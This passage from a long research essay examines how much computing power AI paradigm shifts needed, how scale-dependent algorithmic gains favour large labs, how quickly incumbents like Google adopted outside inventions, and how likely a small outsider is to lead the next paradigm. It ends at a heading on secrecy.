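These figures describe what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, and Barnett thinks that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. They could also run a few chips for longer.

Other gaps in the data make inventions seem to need less computing power than they do. The papers rarely report failed experiments, and Barnett didn't count the earlier work an invention builds on or the later tests at larger scale. A small group can't know in advance which experiment will succeed, so it also needs enough computing power for the ones that fail. The list also leaves out methods that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and everything after pretraining, including human feedback and training for reasoning.

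Companies produced 29 of the 36 inventions and academic groups produced seven. Five of the academic inventions needed no more than three H100s' worth of hardware. These include byte-pair encoding, which splits words into tokens, and FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data around the chip. Llama 3 uses both. The split between companies and academic groups is less reliable than the computing figures because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. For example, DeepSeek had made five of the 17 inventions Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3.

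### Gains that grow with scale

Counting inventions treats the transformer and a slightly better tokeniser as equals. The usual way to compare their value is the compute-equivalent gain, or how many times as much computing the old method would need to match the new one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced this single number with a function of the amount of computing, *C*:

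performance of the new method with *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) FLOP = performance of the old method with *C* FLOP

If *f*(*C*) is always 2, the new method halves the compute everyone needs. If it rises with *C*, the gain is scale-dependent, and whoever does the largest training runs saves the largest share of their compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had already used case studies to sort inventions this way. It classed the transformer as helping mostly at large scale, and layer normalisation and FlashAttention as helping at any scale.

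Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested the idea by training models. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one part of a small modern transformer (3.6 million weights) with an older version and measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same error. Normalising before each layer's work instead of after it reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.87. AdamW (a refinement of Adam) reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler procedure, a newer way of marking word positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of training steps made almost no difference.

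Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives a factor of 3.55, but replacing all four at once gave only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. The early transformer's parts suited each other, so testing the changes one at a time overstates the importance of each.

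They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. Because text is partly unpredictable, no model can get its error below a certain level, so they first subtracted an estimate of that level. Each tenfold increase in computing cut the remaining error by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach the highest error they compared, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolate that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017 training runs. The modern transformer's advantage over the 2017-style one hardly grew with scale.

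### Where the 88% comes from

The other scale-dependent change they identified is Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 rule for dividing extra computing between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended spending it mainly on larger models. With ten times as much computing, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger but uses only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced OpenAI's mistake partly to the small models in its experiments. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, the two rules work about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the difference becomes large only well above that.

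Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. Because successive gains multiply, they used logarithms, which add up, to divide the credit:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using OpenAI's 2020 rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Switch to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
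| Everything else they measured | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The gains from the two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,300. The paper claims that these changes account for 88% of the progress because log 1,300 ÷ log 3,360 is 0.88. Google made one of the changes and its subsidiary DeepMind made the other, so both came from an incumbent, although attention itself had come from Montreal.

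The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the pattern. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's. Anson Ho, who led a 2024 study that put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000, finds the argument for scale dependence fairly persuasive. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he objects that it involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if the difference between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller than they measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. In an abstract on the website of ICML, the conference that accepted their paper in 2026, they reported 6,930, about twice the later figure of 3,360.

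The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published advice on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could narrow the gap.

The share they attributed to scale-dependent changes might still be too low. They credited mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each word, with a constant factor of two because these networks are hard to test at small scale. Forethought cites one study that found a factor of about 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the advantage grew with computing power.

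### Scale, shared progress and company technique

If the value of a method depends so much on scale, companies with similar computing power should get similar results unless some of them have techniques the others lack. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such techniques in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to the computing used to train it:

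log-odds of a right answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress that all developers shared, and the company effect measures what one developer did better than others at the same time. Either can be converted into an equivalent increase in computing. The period effect for late 2024 and early 2025 was 0.69 compared with the first year of the data. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, so a developer in the first year would have needed about 7.5 times as much computing to get the same score.

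Differences between companies could be larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used its computing about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Some of Microsoft's lead may come from training its small Phi models on text written by other models. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Even after the adjustment for date and developer, a model near the top of the range used its computing 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom.

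At the frontier, scale mattered more than all of this. Between Llama 2 in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, the best score in the data rose from 30% to 85%, while training compute rose about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computing power, and calculate that more computing power alone could explain the whole improvement.

That calculation relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which looks too high because other estimates put the largest runs of 2025 not far above 10²⁶. If the figure were 10²⁶, the same formula would attribute about two-thirds of the improvement to scale. Scale would still be the largest factor, and Mertens and colleagues found that it remained the largest when they dropped every model whose computing estimate came from that source. They also left out reasoning models because they didn't know how much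 computing those models used to answer questions.

Below the frontier, technique mattered much more. Among the main developers, the computing needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell about 50-fold over the period. When small developers are included, the drop is nearly 8,000-fold. But many small models learn from the output of larger ones, and Epoch AI notes that the usual count leaves out the computing used for the larger model. Some of small developers' apparent efficiency therefore depends on other developers' expensive training runs.

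The study shows that within one paradigm, a company with better techniques could make very good small models, but hardly anyone reached the frontier without a huge amount of computing power. It can't show how much a paradigm shift is worth, because it starts five years after the transformer was invented, when almost everyone already used transformers.

### How fast do the methods improve?

People who expect small groups to catch up sometimes point to how quickly algorithms improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If so, a model that only the largest companies can afford to train today will be cheap to match in a few years.

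Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such figures can be misleading. He imagines that the transformer is ten times further ahead of the LSTM at 2025 scale than it was at 2018 scale, and that nobody improved it in between. A comparison with the LSTM would show a tenfold gain from algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithm hadn't changed. Someone still training models at 2018 scale would have gained nothing.

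A commenter replied that Epoch AI's data includes models trained with similar amounts of computing power in different years, which should in principle separate the two effects. The commenter conceded that the results are very noisy, because computing power increased over time. Ho, whose study produced the estimate, largely accepts the criticism.

Byrnes also questions a higher figure from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about four times more efficient each year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them cuts the share of time they do useful work from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then get the share back to 60%, someone might count this as a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms. But it only lets the company use the chips it bought, which the figures for computing already include. Byrnes says he isn't sure what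 Amodei meant.

As a check, he considers nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests one way to explain the difference:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (software tuned to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose these factors to be plausible and didn't measure them. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that fits them fairly well. The experiment combined model designs and collections of text from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better text gave a 12-fold gain, and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The article suggests that newer designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger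 training runs possible without breakdowns.

Much of Byrnes's account of the learning algorithm comes from Gundlach and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their results. Another commenter objected that Gundlach's team had tested only six innovations, and listed about 15 others that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used. Someone from the project answered that the paper covers work only up to 2023 and that many of the listed innovations came later. Ho also believes progress has been faster than Byrnes thinks. He guesses that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, counting better data and training after pretraining, though he wouldn't be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold.

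### Cheap to invent, valuable at scale

Eight chips were enough to show that the transformer beat other translation systems, but its largest benefits came years later, in training runs thousands of times bigger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress they studied amounts to a factor of about 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give in ten years. At the 2023 scale, they estimate a factor in the thousands. Google published the method for anyone to use, but groups with little computing power gained much less from it.

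Small groups can still recognise some of these methods. The transformer's advantage was already large at 2017 scale, and Forethought points out that even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM today. But a group limited to 10²⁰ FLOP would have seen almost no benefit from Chinchilla's rule and had no reason to doubt the old one. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods may do worse at small scale and better at large scale, and a small group would naturally discard these.

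Large laboratories can afford to test whether ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. Many don't, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI quotes him saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An outsider with a promising small-scale result can't easily tell whether it is one of these. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a March 2026 follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' paper, draws its evidence from an open contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible on eight H100s. By then, contestants had made training roughly 30 times as efficient as it was with the 2024 program they started from. But none of their methods clearly became more valuable with scale, and the contest's founder expects that some won't work on larger models at all.

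Some of the same researchers have argued that owning more computers will matter less in time. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect diminishing returns to let cheap models approach the performance of the best ones. Their argument is compatible with scale-dependent gains. Suppose a cheap model's error is 1.0 above the minimum. At the transformer's measured slope, a model with ten times as much computing power has an error 0.81 above the minimum, a difference of 0.19. Once both figures have fallen tenfold, to 0.1 and 0.081, the expensive model still has ten times the computing power, but the difference is only 0.019.

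A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), explains that this convergence depends on using a measure with a limit that every model eventually approaches. Prediction error and school maths tests have such a limit, but it is much less clear that finding new proofs or running a company does. If small differences in prediction error continue to produce large differences in what a model can do, as they did for GPT-3, the biggest computers will keep their advantage for longer.

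Byrnes's forecast requires a method with an enormous gain on a small computer, which this research hasn't found. Apart from the two scale-dependent changes, no single change that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave even a twofold gain. Byrnes can reply that they looked only at language models, and that a method modelled on the brain would scale differently. Their experiments don't rule that out. But if the next method resembles the transformer, its inventors could demonstrate it for about the price of a dinner, and any incumbent that read their paper could gain more from the method than they could.

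## How quickly established companies adopted the inventions

A company can adopt a method in two stages, first in research and then in products. Since 2009, researchers at established companies have usually started using an outside method within a year of its demonstration. Products have more often taken about two years, and Google's chatbot took nearly six.

### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser of the 2000s cut a recording into very short frames and estimated which fragment of a speech sound each frame contained. The industry did this with Gaussian mixture models, which describe each sound as a blend of bell curves. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain the weakness of these models using the example of points near the surface of a sphere. A suitable formula can describe these points with a few numbers, but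 a blend of bell curves needs a great many. Hinton and his colleagues expected speech to be similar, since a speaker produces it by varying a fairly small number of things.

In 2009 two of Hinton's students in Toronto, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, trained a deep network on Nvidia chips that slightly beat the best previous result on TIMIT, a small standard set of speech recordings. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021) that this revived the interest of several leading speech groups. Dahl went to Microsoft as an intern. In the summer of 2010 he and researchers there tried the method on Bing Voice Search and cut errors by 16%, according to Knies's *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search*. Mohamed took the method to IBM, and Navdeep Jaitly, another of Hinton's students, took it to Google. Researchers from Toronto and all three companies wrote the 2012 paper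 together.

Microsoft added a deep network for speech recognition to an audio and video search service in June 2012. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) calls this the first commercial release of its kind. The network made 10–20% fewer errors than the best older systems and needed about 30% less processing time. Google released its own network with a new version of Android that summer and cut errors by over 20%, according to *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012). Google's network replaced what *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) describes as a 30-year-old industry standard.

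The first product therefore came about two and a half years after the first demonstration. The network replaced only one part of the recogniser, which probably made the change easier. Some products adopted the method much later. Bing Voice Search, on which Dahl had tested it in 2010, got it only in 2013. According to Beaufays (2015), in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, Google's voicemail transcription had used Gaussian mixtures since its launch in 2009. Google didn't announce the switch to neural networks until 2015.

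### Photo search and the auction of DNNresearch

Google moved faster with photographs. After AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in October 2012, Google's engineers trained similar networks using software the company already had. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) reports that, on Google's own test, the networks had twice the average precision (a measure of how well a search ranks the relevant results) of anything else the engineers had tried. They picked about 2,000 categories from the labels people gave their photos, trained on about 5,000 images per category (the contest had about 1,000), and launched with the 1,100 categories that had the highest precision. Google (2013) announced the new photo search on 23 May, seven months after the contest.

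Google also bought the inventors' company. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed DNNresearch, which had no products, and Hinton auctioned it during the NeurIPS conference in December 2012. A blog by 3M lists the bidders as Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which was then an independent start-up. Google won with a bid of $44 million and completed the purchase in March 2013.

Google turned an outside invention into a product in seven months, the shortest time for any incumbent in these cases. It had the computers, the training software and a service that badly needed the method, because personal photos rarely come with text that a search engine can use. The seven months are counted from AlexNet. If the count starts in May 2011, when the Lugano group's DanNet won its first image contest, adoption took two years.

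### Google Translate

Google took two years to put neural translation into a product, even though its researchers had helped demonstrate it in September 2014. Google had little trouble with the research, and by December 2014 one of its teams was using Montreal's attention mechanism to analyse the grammar of English sentences.

The delay came from making the method practical. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu and Schuster, 2016) attributes it to the amount of computation required and trouble with rare words. The first neural systems only matched the accuracy of Google's phrase-based translator on modest-sized public datasets. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) reports that even improved versions weren't fast or accurate enough for a public service. In 2015 researchers found ways to handle rare words, such as splitting them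 into smaller pieces.

The product team started work that September. The launch was expected to take three years but took 13.5 months, according to *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, a talk about the project (Schuster, 2017). Better algorithms and Google's own AI chips cut the time needed to translate a sentence from ten seconds to 0.2 seconds in two months. Google switched all its Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day, to the neural system in September 2016, and had moved 97 languages by August 2017.

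So about half of the two years passed before the product team began work. A company could have started earlier, but it would have had to solve the rare-word problem itself.

### Why Google held back its chatbots

Google first put the transformer into its most important product, Search. In October 2018 its researchers published BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words. By October 2019, 28 months after the transformer paper, Search was using BERT to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. As with translation, Google needed its own chips to run the model fast enough.

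Google was slow to release its chatbots to the public. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, but didn't let the public try it. It showed a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and let small numbers of people try a restricted version from August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, ten weeks later and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so Google had had most of the technology for almost two years before it released Bard.

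People gave several reasons at the time:

- Chatbots made things up. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff that people expect search results to be right, and that a mistake would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's.
- They could say offensive things. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had pushed to release their chatbot, and that executives had refused, at least once because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 to found Character.AI.
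- They threatened advertising, which brought in about four-fifths of the revenue of Google's parent company in 2021. A former head of Google's advertising business told the New York Times that people who get a perfect answer have no reason to click on an ad.
- They were expensive. John Hennessy, the parent company's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

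The last two reasons fit Arrow's replacement effect, under which a company gains less from a new product that would displace its own sales. Google was using BERT to improve its existing search page within a year, but it didn't release its chatbot, which might have replaced that page. Microsoft had much less to lose because its share of the search market was small, and it added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Google's sudden hurry after ChatGPT's release also fits Gilbert and Newbery's point that the threat of a new competitor can reverse the effect.

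But Google was just as cautious with products that didn't threaten its search advertising. In May 2022 it described Imagen, a diffusion model that makes pictures from captions, but declined to release it, citing possible misuse and biases in the training data. Meta, which had no search business to protect, withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, in November 2022 after three days of complaints that it invented facts. Google's worry about its reputation was reasonable. When an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope in February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

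Both explanations are probably partly right, and they are hard to separate because a company with a very profitable product also has a valuable reputation to protect. Google's handling of Imagen suggests that it would have been slow to release a chatbot even if it had no advertising revenue to protect. The fear of losing revenue turned out to be exaggerated, at least at first, since Google's search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. That doesn't show what executives believed in 2021, though.

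The caution affected products far more than research. Google trained PaLM, which used far more computing than GPT-3, while still keeping LaMDA from the public. Because its research had continued, Google could release Bard less than four months after ChatGPT.

### Diffusion and reasoning models

Google's researchers were using diffusion to generate speech by September 2020, three months after the Berkeley paper. OpenAI published an improved version for images in February 2021, and the model that beat BigGAN came three months later. OpenAI began selling access to DALL·E 2, its first image product based on diffusion, in July 2022, 25 months after the Berkeley paper. Google didn't offer Imagen to its cloud customers until 2023.

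The start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, a month after OpenAI's product. It had paid for the computing that the Munich group needed to train a larger version of latent diffusion, about 150,000 GPU-hours, which cost roughly $600,000. Unlike OpenAI and Google, it let anyone download the model. OpenAI, the incumbent, had a much larger budget, but this gave it little advantage in how quickly it brought a method from outside to the public.

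The first demonstration of a reasoning model was a product, OpenAI's o1, which was released to paying users on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and the Chinese company Alibaba released one the following week. Google released its first in December, after 14 weeks, and Anthropic in February 2025, after about five months. These companies were probably working on similar methods before o1 appeared, so the intervals measure how quickly they could release a rival. Learning the method from scratch would have taken them longer.

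### Did the lags shrink?

The table gives the time from each demonstration to an incumbent's first product. It splits vision into digits and photographs, and includes speech because speech was the first large industry to adopt deep networks. For human feedback, the period ends when OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for paying customers.

| Method | Demonstration | First research use by an incumbent | First product from an incumbent | Product lag |
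|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks for digits | 1989, Bell Labs | Same work | Mid-1990s, reading cheques | About 6 years |
| Deep networks for speech | 2009, Toronto | By 2010, Microsoft | June 2012, Microsoft | About 2½ years |
| Deep networks for photographs | October 2012, Toronto | By early 2013, Google | May 2013, Google | 7 months |
| Neural translation | September 2014, Google and Montreal | Same work | September 2016, Google | 2 years |
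| Transformer | June 2017, Google | Same work | October 2019, Google Search | 2 years 4 months |
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind | Same work | January 2022, OpenAI | 4 years 7 months |
| Diffusion | June 2020, Berkeley | September 2020, Google | July 2022, OpenAI | 2 years 1 month |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | September 2024, OpenAI | Same work | Same day, OpenAI; December 2024, Google | None; 3 months for a rival |

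Product lags have not steadily shortened. Half of them fall between two and two and a half years, and the second shortest is from 2013. Human feedback took so long to reach products mainly because nobody in 2017 had a language model good enough to be worth training that way. The lag for reasoning models is much shorter than the others, but a single case from a company that already sold chatbots to millions of people doesn't establish a trend.

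The research lags are more consistent. In four of the rows, outsiders made or helped make the demonstration, and each time an incumbent's researchers were using the method within about a year. Four cases is a small sample, and all come from a period when researchers published nearly everything. In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, Yann LeCun said that others could sometimes reproduce a result within days and that no leading group was more than "a couple of months" ahead. He attributed this to open publication, but the leading companies have since become much more secretive.

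These research lags are within the two years that Byrnes allows between obscurity and superintelligence, but many of the product lags are longer. The research lags are more relevant to his scenario, because a company can train a model with a new method at the largest scale available without selling it. But both kinds of lag start when someone shows that a method beats its rivals. Byrnes expects the next method to look unimpressive until very late, and established companies have sometimes ignored methods for decades while they looked unimpressive.

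### Slow companies, or a method that did not work yet?

Neural networks had been through such a period before 2009. LeCun said in the same interview that people abandoned them between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s even though "we had evidence that they were working". Vincent Vanhoucke of Google called the gap in speech recognition a 20-year dry spell. If companies were simply slow to adopt neural networks, they might also be slow to adopt future inventions.

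Established companies had a fairly good reason for being slow to adopt neural networks in speech recognition. Hinton and colleagues write that two decades before their paper, neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms were good enough to train networks with many layers on a lot of data. Networks with one hidden layer worked, but not well enough to displace Gaussian mixtures, which engineers had refined for years. Bengio and colleagues mention two groups that built neural recognisers on special hardware and roughly matched the best systems of the time. A company with a well-tuned recogniser gains little from replacing it with one that is equally good. Some companies did use neural networks to supply extra information to the older models.

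For photographs, it is possible to estimate when the method became practical. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fastest computer in the world in late 1993, Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, could do about 1.24 × 10¹¹ operations per second:

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (1.24 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4 million seconds, or about 47 days

That is for a single training run at full speed, and the team would have needed many runs to find a design that worked. By 2005, a hundred ordinary servers, each doing 5 billion useful operations per second, could have finished one run in about 12 days. Google had far more servers than that, though coordinating them on one network would have been difficult. The million labelled photographs were still missing, and Li's group didn't publish ImageNet until 2009. Understanding AI points out that collecting the photographs would have been hugely expensive before image search and Mechanical Turk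 existed.

So established companies could hardly have built AlexNet in the 1990s, and by this estimate they missed the opportunity for three to seven years. Three is the better figure if they had to wait for ImageNet, and seven if they should have collected the photographs themselves. Convolutional networks were reading bank cheques by the mid-1990s, so a reader of Understanding AI's article goes a bit too far in arguing that the conventional wisdom was right because none of AlexNet's components worked well until someone combined them.

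AI's reputation also affected adoption. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), a dissertation based partly on interviews with researchers, says that companies in the 1990s associated AI with hype and disappointment. People who wanted to sell them a method from AI had to call it something else. By the summer of 2010, Microsoft was willing to let an intern try a deep network on its voice-search data.

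### How outside ideas reached large budgets

The cheapest way for an established company to get a method is to read about it. Google's engineers built networks like AlexNet from the published description before the company acquired the rights to the original, and OpenAI built GPT on the transformer, which Google had published. Google could have kept it secret, at least for a while. In *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, Jacobs reports that Hinton asked Dean in December 2025 whether Google regretted publishing it, and that Dean said no.

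A paper leaves out much of what its authors know, so companies also hire the authors. Internships brought deep networks into the speech groups, and Hinton joined Google as what Jacobs calls a "64-year-old intern". The blog Marginally Interesting (2014) noted that LeCun went to Facebook in December 2013 to run its new AI laboratory. He was surprised to find a small group there already using convolutional networks to recognise faces. Two of the people who made diffusion work also joined companies later. Jonathan Ho went to Google and Yang Song went to OpenAI.

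Buying a company brings in a whole team at once. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, 13 months after outbidding it for DNNresearch. Estimates of the price range from $400 million to $600 million. DeepMind had about 50 employees and no significant products, and Yoshua Bengio told MIT Technology Review that he thought Google mainly wanted the people. He estimated that the world had about 50 experts in deep learning and that about a dozen of them worked at DeepMind. If Google was paying only for those experts, each one cost it $33–50 million, compared with about $15 million for each of the three people at DNNresearch. Facebook, Twitter, Yahoo, Intel and Dropbox also bought AI companies in the next few years.

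More recently, large companies have licensed a start-up's technology and hired its staff without buying the company. Contrary Research's *Why AI Isn't Leapfrogging Incumbents* (2024), an opinion piece by an investor, describes three such deals from that year and says several took this form to avoid regulators' attention. Microsoft paid $650 million to license Inflection's models and hired most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept. Google's agreement with Character.AI bought out investors at 2.5 times the company's $1 billion valuation and brought back Shazeer and De Freitas, who had left because Google wouldn't release their chatbot. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025) introduces Shazeer as one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

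In a partnership, the outsider keeps control of its own research. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, and by May 2020 it had built a computer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI. In return, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products. Bing's chatbot was running on GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI announced the model.

Contrary Research took the arrangement as evidence that start-ups can't escape the incumbents. It quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that his company had all the rights and capability it would need if OpenAI disappeared: "We are below them, above them, around them." This view now looks wrong for OpenAI. When the two companies renegotiated in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of OpenAI and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. By then OpenAI was signing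 computing contracts with several of Microsoft's competitors.

OpenAI had itself become an established company. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also became one, with investments from Amazon and Google. Both companies stayed independent but trained their largest models mostly on computers their investors owned.

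## What the history implies about who will lead

OpenAI and Anthropic both became leaders within a few years of starting, so incumbents can lose ground to newcomers. But both companies grew by scaling up a method that Google had published. It would be harder for a small group to find the next paradigm itself and then lead the field with it.

### Multiplying the chances

Three things would have to happen:

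- Arrival: a new paradigm appears before LLMs become good enough to take over AI research from people. After that point AI systems would probably do most of the searching, and incumbents own the best ones.
- Origin: an outsider is the first to make the new method work.
- Lead: the outsider stays ahead of every incumbent until the method is so powerful that catching up no longer matters.

If each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, they multiply:

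chance that an outsider leads = arrival × origin × lead

With 0.4 for arrival, 0.5 for origin and 0.1 for the lead, the answer is 2%. These values are only illustrations, but changing the last one shows where much of the disagreement lies:

| Chance of keeping the lead | Result | Whose argument it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4% | Alexander: laboratories adopt the method within months |
| 0.1 | 2% | The starting example |
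| 0.6 | 12% | Byrnes: almost everyone ignores the method until it is nearly finished |

Neither writer has published a figure for this, so the values are guesses at what their arguments imply. Byrnes also thinks LLMs will never be good enough, which would put the value for arrival close to 1 and the result at about 30%.

Greenblatt falls somewhere between them. He gave a 3% chance to a narrower event, in which a small team reaches superintelligence within two weeks on very few chips, so the broader event must be at least as likely. If he accepted probabilities of 0.4 for arrival and 0.5 for origin, he would have to give the outsider at least a 0.15 chance of keeping its lead.

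Multiplying averages can also mislead, because a cheap method would help an outsider both get there first and keep the lead. Suppose the next method is equally likely to be cheap or expensive to develop. If it is cheap, outsiders get there first 80% of the time and then keep their lead 18% of the time. If it is expensive, those figures are 20% and 2%. The averages are still 50% and 10%, but most of the outsiders who get there first will have found a cheap method, so their chance of keeping the lead is about 15%, and the overall estimate rises from 2% to 3%.

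### What eight cases can tell a forecaster

The history of the eight shifts is most useful for estimating where shifts originate. Outsiders have a clear claim to four of the inventions, and to seven on a generous count. If we start with no opinion about how often outsiders make such inventions, four out of eight suggests a rate between about 21% and 79%. The real uncertainty is larger because some people appear in several cases.

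Counting inventions overstates how often outsiders lead, though, because an idea gives no one a lead until it works. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published diffusion in 2015, but it had no advantage over GANs for five years. If we instead count who first demonstrated that each idea worked, outsiders account for between one and three of the eight shifts. If their share is one in four, the 2% in the starting example falls to 1%.

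The history teaches us much less about keeping a lead. None of the university groups stayed ahead for long. Google bought the Toronto team's company within five months of the ImageNet contest, OpenAI released GPT five months after Howard and Ruder's paper, and OpenAI improved on Berkeley's diffusion model within a year. But these groups had published their methods and mostly weren't trying to keep anyone out, so their experience is a poor guide to whether a company that hides its methods can stay ahead.

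OpenAI's language models come closest to a test, if OpenAI counted as an outsider in 2018. The company led Google in public chatbots until at least 2023. Google's reluctance to release its own chatbot and Microsoft's billion-dollar investment both helped OpenAI a good deal.

### Outsiders with money

Most of the outsiders in the eight cases were university groups or students. Since 2025, some well-known researchers have instead founded companies to pursue methods that the leading laboratories don't rely on.

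Yann LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a well-funded company developing world models, which are networks that learn from video and other recordings to predict what will happen next. LeCun wants them to predict a compressed description of a scene, because much of the fine detail is unpredictable. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, also well funded, to build systems that learn from their own experience through reinforcement learning instead of from human text. This is close to what Byrnes has in mind when he compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero.

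Clark reports in *Import AI 482* that a third company, Noeri, has raised $110 million. Its founders, Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, want many small, specialised models that keep learning after release, instead of a few huge ones that stop learning. Part of their plan, in which a small model directs a team of other models and tools, is less of a departure from current practice.

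At $2 per chip-hour, with the chips doing useful work 40% of the time, Noeri's money would buy:

55 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is less than the largest training runs of 2025 used, but about 4,000 times what Byrnes thinks the next method will need. It would also pay for about 80 inventions of the size Barnett expects to be typical in 2028. Noeri has to pay salaries too, but it could still afford to demonstrate almost any of the earlier methods. Companies like this are well funded even though their methods are outside the mainstream.

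Well-funded startups make it more likely that an outsider will find the next paradigm first. They have no chatbot revenue to protect, so Arrow's replacement effect doesn't weaken their incentive to innovate, and they can pay for experiments that a university can't. They can also keep their methods secret and raise more money if an experiment works.

These companies aren't obscure, though. Byrnes's scenario depends on almost everyone ignoring the new method, and people in the large laboratories are unlikely to ignore LeCun or Silver. An incumbent could start similar work as soon as one of these companies showed a good result, or offer to buy the company, as Google did with DeepMind.

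### Secrecy
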